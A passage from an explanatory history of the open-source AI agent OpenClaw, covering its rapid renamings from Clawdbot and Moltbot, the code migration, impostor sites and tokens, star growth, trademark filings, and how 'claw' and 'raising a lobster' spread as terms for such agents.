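Steinberger estimated that he spent about ten hours on the secrecy alone, which he called "so stupid". During the preparations, he still wondered whether to keep the name Moltbot.

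According to the commit times Willison published, the README carried the name Moltbot for less than 56 hours, from the evening of 27 January to 03:15 on 30 January, Vienna time. When Fridman referred to the "two-day MoltBot saga", Steinberger joked that it had been two years. Steinberger slept after the first renaming, then slept again before he thought of the name OpenClaw. If those were the nights of 27 and 28 January, he thought of it on the 29th, less than a day before he introduced it.

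### Three hours on 30 January

According to OpenClaw's lore page, the migration took three hours. In that time the team moved the code to its new GitHub address, secured @openclaw with the gold checkmark that X gives to business accounts, and released the npm packages. They also moved the documentation to docs.openclaw.ai. The announcement had more than 200,000 views after 90 minutes.

This time Steinberger had help with the renaming. A contributor called Onur handled GitHub. Shadow, who had written the Discord support, secured the project's custom Discord address and removed malware. Others made logos and text art. Steinberger wrote in the announcement that the project had outgrown what he could maintain alone and that he had spent the previous few days adding maintainers.

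The project's other records support the three hours but not the starting time. According to the lore page, the team gathered at 4am GMT, which is 5am in Vienna, but the README had already changed at 03:15 Vienna time. The Mac app's release feed (OpenClaw, 2026) dates the first version under the new name to 06:24, three hours and nine minutes after the README change. The lore page may have the wrong hour, or the code may have been ready before the team started, since a commit records when a programmer saves a change on his own computer, which can be well before he publishes it.

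Steinberger said that this time he "managed everything in one go" and that almost nothing went wrong.

### Renaming the code

Codex took about ten hours to rename the project. Steinberger told Fridman that the job was "a bit more tricky than a search replace" because he wanted to change the name inside the program as well as on the outside.

The old name was the product's title in the documentation, the command people typed and the package they installed. It was also part of folder names on users' computers and of environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. The commit that changed the name to OpenClaw includes a spelling rule, with "OpenClaw" for the product, the app and headings, and `openclaw` for commands, packages, paths and settings. Apple's systems needed another form, an identifier based on the project's web address written backwards, such as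 `bot.molt`.

One instruction in the commit shows how the names had piled up. It told users what to type if they had been logged out of WhatsApp:

| | Command to log in again | Folder with the login details |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commit | `moltbot login` | `~/.clawdbot/credentials/` |
| After the commit | `openclaw login` | `~/.clawdbot/credentials/` |

The command now had the newest name, but the folder's name was still two brand names behind. Changing the folder's name in the instructions would have been easy, but the folder was already on thousands of users' computers. A program that looked for `.openclaw` instead would have found none of their settings, logins or past conversations.

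The team therefore wrote code to move the old data automatically. A test that OpenClaw keeps for this code shows how it was supposed to work for someone who had been through both earlier names:

1. The test creates a `.moltbot` folder containing a small file. It also creates `.clawdbot` as a link, a kind of signpost that leads to the first folder.
2. It runs the migration.
3. It checks that the file is now in `.openclaw`.
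4. It checks that the file can still be opened through `.moltbot` and `.clawdbot`.

Users may have written scripts that refer to the old folders, and the links from the last step keep those scripts working.

The team took a similar approach to the command. The source code includes a tiny package named `moltbot`, described as a "Compatibility shim that forwards to openclaw". It passes whatever the user types with the old command to the new program. This suggests that Steinberger had recovered the npm name he lost on 27 January, or expected to, but the source code alone doesn't prove that he published the package there.

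Developers who had built on the software also had to make changes. On 31 January, mgpai22 (2026) proposed the necessary changes to moltworker, a Cloudflare project for running the agent on that company's servers. The setting `CLAWDBOT_GATEWAY_TOKEN` became `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_TOKEN`, and the file `clawdbot.json` became `openclaw.json`. mgpai22 labelled this a breaking change because anyone using the old setting had to rename it. The code could still restore backups made under the old name.

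It's odd that this change went straight from Clawdbot to OpenClaw, in a project named after Moltbot. The Mac release feed may explain this, since it skips from a version of 25 January, when the software was still Clawdbot, to the first OpenClaw version on the 30th. Moltbot apparently never got past the beta that Steinberger mentioned to Fridman. Although people had read about Moltbot for three days, those who installed only finished releases probably never had a program by that name on their computers.

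The renaming still had some of the faults of a plain search and replace. The release notes give the package's new name as `openclaw` and then refer to "a openclaw compatibility shim", although a compatibility shim would be for an old name. The same sentence in the beta notes had `moltbot` in both places, so the mistake was probably made in the first renaming and carried over in the second.

Other traces took weeks to disappear. OpenClaw was still replacing the remaining `bot.molt` identifiers with `ai.openclaw` in version 2026.2.25 (OpenClaw, 2026). Support for the old environment variables and the `.moltbot` folder ended on 23 March, more than seven weeks after the renaming, according to realvco's *v2026.3.22* (2026), a summary of a later release. OpenClaw's *chore!: remove moltbot legacy state/config support* removed the folder but kept the older `.clawdbot` location in the list of places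 to look for settings, which makes sense if far more people had used Clawdbot than Moltbot. It also kept `.moldbot`, which was never one of the project's five names and may have been an early misspelling of "Moltbot" that then had to be supported.

The first OpenClaw release began requiring a password or other form of authentication to run the gateway, a change unrelated to the new name. The few users who had turned authentication off had to set it up after updating before the agent would work again.

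### What still went wrong

Keeping the name secret protected the accounts, but anyone could use it once it was public. According to the lore page, traders launched an OPENCLAW token on pump.fun within minutes, using artwork that the project's contributors had published 20 minutes earlier. Accounts with paid business verification promoted the token. The gold checkmark was meant to identify the real @openclaw, but it was weak protection because an impostor could buy one too.

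The other problem Steinberger mentioned was a copy of the website that served malware. The podcast transcript has him saying that someone copied the site and that trademark rules kept him from getting "OpenClaw.AI". The domain claim can't be right, because openclaw.ai is the project's real address. The rename commit moved the installers there from molt.bot, and the announcement sent new users there.

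He more likely meant an address with one of the older names. A few sentences later, the transcript has "claw.bot" as an address he must give to Anthropic, which is almost certainly clawd.bot, the address Clawdbot used for its installers until the first renaming. The garbled "OpenClaw.AI" could be "clawbot" with the ending .ai, where Malwarebytes had found a convincing copy of the site by 29 January. The two names sound similar, and Steinberger had said he wasn't allowed to use the spelling "clawbot". If this is correct, the copy was online before the software became OpenClaw, so the second renaming didn't cause it. Malwarebytes had found no malware in the copied code, but the owner could have added some before Steinberger spoke to Fridman.

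An impostor very likely wrote the message attributed to Steinberger in 24-7 Press Release's *The Final Evolution* (2026), published the day after the renaming. The message wrongly gives the project's new home as openclaw.my and apologises for changing the name three times in three days, when Steinberger had changed it twice.

| | Moltbot, 27 January | OpenClaw, 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Anthropic's trademark request | Steinberger's dislike of "Moltbot" |
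| Time to prepare | A few days of searching, then a decision in about an hour | Probably one or two days, including about ten hours of planning |
| Secrecy | Names discussed openly on Discord | A small group, decoy names and a watch on Twitter |
| Names reserved | Web addresses and an npm account, but not the main package | Web addresses except .com, and a full list of accounts to register |
| What went wrong | Lost the old X handle, his personal GitHub name and the npm package | A fake token and impostors, but no known loss of an account |

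Much of the improvement shown in the table came from lessons Steinberger learned in the first attempt, but he also had advantages that he couldn't have had on 27 January. He could choose when to act because no lawyers were waiting, and he could pay $10,000 for a handle. He was also giving up a name that had existed for only three days, so its old accounts were worth much less to a thief than @clawdbot had been.

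### Did the changes slow the project down?

GitHub stars are the easiest way to check, although the number at the first renaming is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* reported that the project had recently reached 60,000, while figures as low as 15,000 circulated. Rapid growth could explain much of this gap. According to AI Insight Log's *How OpenClaw Overtook React as GitHub’s Fastest‑Growing Project*, the project gained 25,310 stars on 26 January alone, so a two-day-old count would have been far too low.

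That article calls for some caution, because it also says the project collected 245,000 stars in two months, though the project was more than three months old when it reached that number. But the figure of 60,000 stars for 27 January fits the other evidence, including the count of 61,500 that the imitation website had copied by the 29th.

The later figures are more reliable. The project had just over 100,000 stars on 30 January. Fridman gave more than 175,000 during his interview and more than 180,000 in the introduction, and Willison recorded 196,000 on 15 February. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, reported over 199,000 shortly afterwards. The count was about 247,000 on 2 March, and Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 372,800 on 19 May.

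| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | about 60,000 | – |
| 30 January | just over 100,000 | about 13,000 |
| 15 February | 196,000 | about 6,000 |
| 2 March | about 247,000 | about 3,400 |
| 19 May | 372,800 | about 1,600 |

The project gained some 40,000 stars in the three days it was called Moltbot, which were also its most chaotic. The daily gain had peaked just before the first renaming and fell from then on. Interest in anything that spreads this fast usually fades, and the fall continued for months after the name had settled, so the changes of name may not have ended the boom.

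The renamings may also have helped, since each was a news story. Moltbook, a social network for agents, arrived in the same week and also drew attention to the software. According to The Information, the software only began to reach the mainstream because of Moltbook. Nobody can separate these effects with a single curve.

Stars have other limits as a measure. GitHub keeps them when a project moves to a new address, so renaming a project can't lower the total. People often star software they never install, and they rarely remove the star later. Someone who starred the real project and then installed a copy from a fake website would count as a success. Download figures would be closer to actual use, but they restart at zero whenever a package is renamed.

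The releases are better evidence of how the renaming affected the project. The Mac feed has no finished version between 25 and 30 January, then two OpenClaw versions 32 hours apart. Development continued during those five days, because the release of the 30th contains dozens of improvements from many contributors and much of the security work that Steinberger counted in his announcement as 34 commits. He didn't say that the renaming had delayed the release, but he was working on names during those days. Anyone who waited for a finished release also had to wait for the security fixes.

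## How the lobster and molting spread beyond the project

### From Clawd to Molty

The project kept its lobster through both renamings. In the README history that Willison published, the first line changes from "Moltbot" to "OpenClaw" on 30 January, but the lobster emoji before the name stays.

Steinberger didn't rename the character again, so it is still called Molty, a name from the three days when the software was Moltbot. He could hardly have gone back to Clawd, because Anthropic had objected to that word.

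The lobster dates from November, but the molting theme seems to have arrived with the trademark request. The lore page of 3 December doesn't mention molting, and the first known uses date from 27 January. Secure Your Trademark quotes Steinberger as saying that the name change "Wasn't my decision", but also that "Molt fits perfectly" because "It's what lobsters do to grow." The project's documentation adopted the idea of molting as growth. The lobster's creed, which had included a promise to remember a workaround for exclamation marks, now has a promise to remember "that molting is growth".

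The slogan "New shell, same lobster soul" was also a fair technical description, whether or not Steinberger intended it. The assistant's character was in a file called SOUL.md, which didn't have to change when the software was renamed. A shell is also the program that runs typed commands, which is the basis for the lore page's joke that Steinberger "Gave a lobster shell access".

Later edits also applied the name Molty to the period when the lobster was called Clawd. On OpenClaw's current lore page, Molty posts Steinberger's list of folders on 3 December, when the character was still Clawd. By August 2026, the project's README contained the line "OpenClaw was built for Molty, a space lobster AI assistant". The 3 December README had named Clawd in the same role, so the change removed the original pun on Claude.

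### Twenty attempts at a face

On 27 January, Steinberger told the agent to "make yourself a new face" and gave it access to image generation. According to the lore page, it made more than 20 attempts, including potato-like space aliens, a lobster that resembled a Krogan (an alien species in the video game series *Mass Effect*) and a logo for "STARCLAW SOLUTIONS", a company the agent invented. The favourites were cute lobsters, confident "tech" lobsters and bartender lobsters in suspenders.

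The agent probably sent written descriptions to a separate image model, since Claude answers in text. Image models usually start from random noise, so the same description gives a different picture each time. The lore page's conclusion is that "Brute force works", and an agent makes it easy to try many times.

One attempt to make the mascot "5 years older" produced a man's face on a lobster's body and became a meme. The lore page says cryptocurrency traders were comparing it with "Handsome Squidward" within minutes, though it may exaggerate the timing. Handsome Squidward is an image from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* in which a sour-faced character suddenly has a chiselled jaw.

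People made the artwork for the second renaming. A contributor called ELU drew logos and a banner in the style of a Western, with the words "THE CLAW IS THE LAW". William Hurley, a quantum computing entrepreneur known as whurley, made pictures out of text characters.

OpenClaw later wrote formal brand rules, partly for agents to follow, and published them as a skill, a set of instructions an agent reads before starting a task. The skill covers colours, lettering, the logo and tone of voice, and includes an instruction to check who owns an image before copying it. That check might prevent an honest mistake, but it wouldn't have stopped the traders who took the project's artwork for their token on 30 January.

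### Clawtributors

The lore page lists several jokes from the night of 30 January as new traditions, including "Yee-claw", "Claw abiding citizens" and "Clawntroversy". It uses "Claw Crew" for the people who worked through the night and "Moltiverse" for the wider community.

The joke word "Clawtributor" is also a role on the project's Discord server. The role was still in use on 17 September 2026, when Kip (2026) announced receiving it in *The Clawtributor*. Kip is an AI agent that runs on OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, for a man called Ben Welsh, so the word marked membership for software as well as for people. Kip's first change to the core project had just been accepted. It fixed long names that ran into the next column of a settings screen. The announcement is the agent's own, but it gives the pull request number, so anyone can check the contribution.

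The OpenClaw Foundation uses the same vocabulary. When OpenClaw announced the foundation in the summer of 2026, it thanked "every clawtributor" and described hiring as adding "more crustaceans to the tank". It also reported 34 ClawCon meetings in 16 countries, which people could check against the events. Its claim of "4.5 million new claws being born every week" is promotional. The announcement doesn't define a birth, and one person can set up many agents, so readers can't treat the number as a count of new users.

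### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January, one day after Steinberger announced the name Moltbot. It is a forum where AI agents post and comment while people read. The name evidently joins "Moltbot" to the "book" in Facebook. If so, Schlicht chose it within about a day. He has said that an AI assistant wrote all the code, which would help explain the quick launch.

Sections of the Moltbook forum are called "submolts", after Reddit's "subreddits". In February, Moltbook added a lobster-themed maths puzzle to keep humans out.

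Schlicht kept the name Moltbook when the software became OpenClaw two days after the forum's launch. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the forum still had its original name in late 2026. Most users of the software probably never installed anything called Moltbot, so many people probably know that name, which lasted three days, only through a website that Steinberger didn't make. The word also lost its meaning there, since a "submolt" has nothing to do with shedding a shell.

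MoltMatch, an experimental dating service on which agents create profiles for their owners, appeared in the news in February. Steinberger had dropped the name Moltbot by then, so MoltMatch more likely took its name from Moltbook than from the software. People increasingly used "molt" for places where agents meet and "claw" for the agents themselves.

### "Claw" as a general word

The best early evidence for "claw" as a generic term is a post on X by Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", three weeks after the software became OpenClaw. He wrote that he had bought a small Mac to experiment with "Claws". He was wary of running OpenClaw but liked the concept, and he listed some smaller programs of the same type: NanoClaw, zeroclaw, ironclaw, picoclaw and nanobot. The last of these has no "claw" in its name, so he was using the word for a kind of program.

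In *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, Willison (2026) agreed that "Claw" was "becoming a term of art". He defined it as an AI agent that generally runs on personal hardware, communicates through messaging services, and can both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. He added that the word had an established emoji.

Others soon used "claw" in much the same way. Battelle (2026) observed on 23 March, in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, that AI agents now had a mascot, "and it's a crustacean". A GeekWire report from May uses the phrase "claw-like agentic workflows", and Microsoft contrasts its own product with "your average claw in the wild". But these writers all also mention OpenClaw, and a reader who hadn't heard of it would have trouble understanding the word. "Claw" had become trade jargon by mid-2026, but there is little sign that the wider English-speaking public used it.

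Product names are weaker evidence, since a company may choose one to benefit from OpenClaw's fame. They also don't show whether a product contains any of OpenClaw's code. Koetsier's *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer* describes NanoClaw, a separate program by Gavriel Cohen, as a lightweight alternative. Karpathy put its core at about 4,000 lines of code and liked that it runs everything in containers, closed-off environments that limit what a program can access. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, installs OpenClaw itself together with NVIDIA's language models and security software. Another company, Genspark, calls its product just "Claw" in its *Claw Brand Guidelines*.

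Several companies claimed or applied for trademarks on names containing "Claw". ZeroClaw Labs' *ZeroClaw Trademark Policy* (2026) claims "ZeroClaw" as a trademark from February, when OpenClaw was only weeks old. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/013* (2026) lists an application of 13 March for ClawSentry, software meant to keep such agents safe. *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/014* (2026) lists an application for ArkClaw from Lemon Inc., an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, applied for EnterpriseClaw in July, according to *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/031* (2026). These applications show that companies expected the word to help sell agents, but not that anyone used the products.

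### Lobsters inside Microsoft

Omar Shahine, a Microsoft employee, built a personal assistant on OpenClaw in his spare time and called it Lobster. It had its own Apple ID and email address, sent his family reminders, and handled travel plans. He showed it to a group inside the company on 26 February, and by 31 March he had a new job leading what became Project Lobster. The project aimed to bring OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software.

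Another employee, Jakob Werner, was working on a desktop app called ClawPilot internally, a blend of "claw" and Copilot, Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants. GeekWire reported more than 3,000 daily users inside the company on 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier. Shahine named his own ClawPilot assistant "Sebastien", after the crab in *The Little Mermaid*. His blog had a picture of Ninja Cat, Microsoft's unofficial mascot, riding the OpenClaw lobster. A few months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared OpenClaw to a virus.

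404 Media reported that Microsoft changed ClawPilot's name to Scout when it announced the product to the public, although the product remained part of Project Lobster. Microsoft hasn't explained the change. Because it sells to security departments, it had an obvious reason to avoid a name that recalled OpenClaw's reputation, but it did not hide the connection. It describes Scout as "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology", and the foundation's announcement quotes Nadella on "enterprise grade Claws".

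### "Raising a lobster" in China

In China, the lobster caught on more widely than the project's name. By March 2026 people there were talking about "raising a lobster" (养龙虾, *yǎng lóngxiā*), which RealTime Mandarin's *How to "raise the lobster"* defines as training one's OpenClaw assistant. The expression came from the logo, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). This is plausible, since a picture of a lobster needs no translation and most Chinese speakers would miss an English pun on Claude.

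*Yǎng* also suits the software. It is the ordinary word for keeping a pet or rearing livestock, and an OpenClaw agent needs continual attention and a supply of paid tokens. In the Chinese phrase, the lobster grows because its owner looks after it. The phrase doesn't refer to the molting that makes the lobster grow in the English jokes, or to the project's name changes.

The expression "raising a lobster" reached people far outside the software industry. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing, who was raising one to help organise his knowledge of his industry. Sinica Podcast, which made the expression its phrase of the week, reports that nearly 1,000 people gathered outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on 6 March for a free installation event. It also quotes a Chinese article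 claiming that "the whole country is obsessed". The turnout is much better evidence of the expression's spread than that claim, though the crowd was made up of developers and enthusiasts, and the help was free.

Journalists and academics adopted the phrase quickly. The state broadcaster CGTN published *'Raise a lobster' in China* (2026) on 12 March, and *Fortune* published Gordon's *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026) two days later. In *China’s OpenClaw craze*, the business school professor Fang called OpenClaw a "cultural phenomenon". CGTN also described one person using a fleet of AI "lobsters" to do the work of a team of 50. This is good evidence that "lobster" was used to mean an agent, but the introduction to CGTN's programme gives no example to support the number. Investors looked for other companies that might profit from the "lobster trade".

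Global Voices reported on 6 April that many people's enthusiasm had faded in less than a month, because setting up an agent was slow, difficult and expensive for anyone without technical skills. The word "lobster" was still in use eight days later, when a repost of ifanr's *Microsoft wants to pre-install Lobster on all Windows computers* applied it to another company's software. The article describes a planned Microsoft agent, which it calls "MS-Claw", as having "OpenClaw-like" abilities. The headline might refer to Project Lobster, but given that description, "Lobster" more likely means this type of agent in general. If so, Chinese speakers had turned the mascot into a general term, much as English-speaking programmers had done with part of the name.

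### Who owns "OpenClaw"?

Steinberger's side applied to register the new name before the public knew it. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026) lists an application for OPENCLAW from 13 February, which claims priority from an Austrian application of 29 January. The README changed early on 30 January. An international treaty lets someone who files in one country keep that filing date in others if they apply there within six months. Anyone who learned the name on 30 January and then applied to register it would therefore have been too late.

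The Austrian date also supports Steinberger's account of a planned renaming, because he must have settled on the name by the 29th.

The applicant is Amantus Machina GmbH, which appears to be Steinberger's own company, not the foundation. The British application dates from just before he announced his move to OpenAI and the plan for a foundation, and he may have transferred the rights since. The application covers downloadable and online AI software and virtual assistants.

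Di Wang has applied in the US and Britain to trademark "Clawbot", the name Steinberger said he wasn't allowed to use. Gleanmark's *CLAWBOT Trademark* dates the US application to 5 February, nine days after the change to Moltbot, and shows no decision yet. *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/016* (2026) dates the British application to 30 March. Both cover AI services. If Anthropic opposes either one, an official may have to decide whether "Clawbot" is too close to "Claude", a question left open when Steinberger quickly agreed to change his project's name.

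The popularity of "claw" could become a problem for OpenClaw. Trademark law doesn't let anyone own the ordinary name for a type of product. If "claw" comes to mean any agent of this kind, "OpenClaw" will start to sound like a description of an open-source claw, and the name's owner will find it harder to object to a rival with "Claw" in its name. The foundation adds to this risk whenever it writes about "claws" in lower case.

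ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Foundation wins ICANN application for .claw top-level domain* (2026) reports that the foundation has also won the right to run internet addresses ending in .claw from ICANN, the organisation that oversees such endings. The report is an AI-generated summary of a post Steinberger made on X on 9 October, and it cites no ICANN record. It may describe an early stage of the application as the final award.
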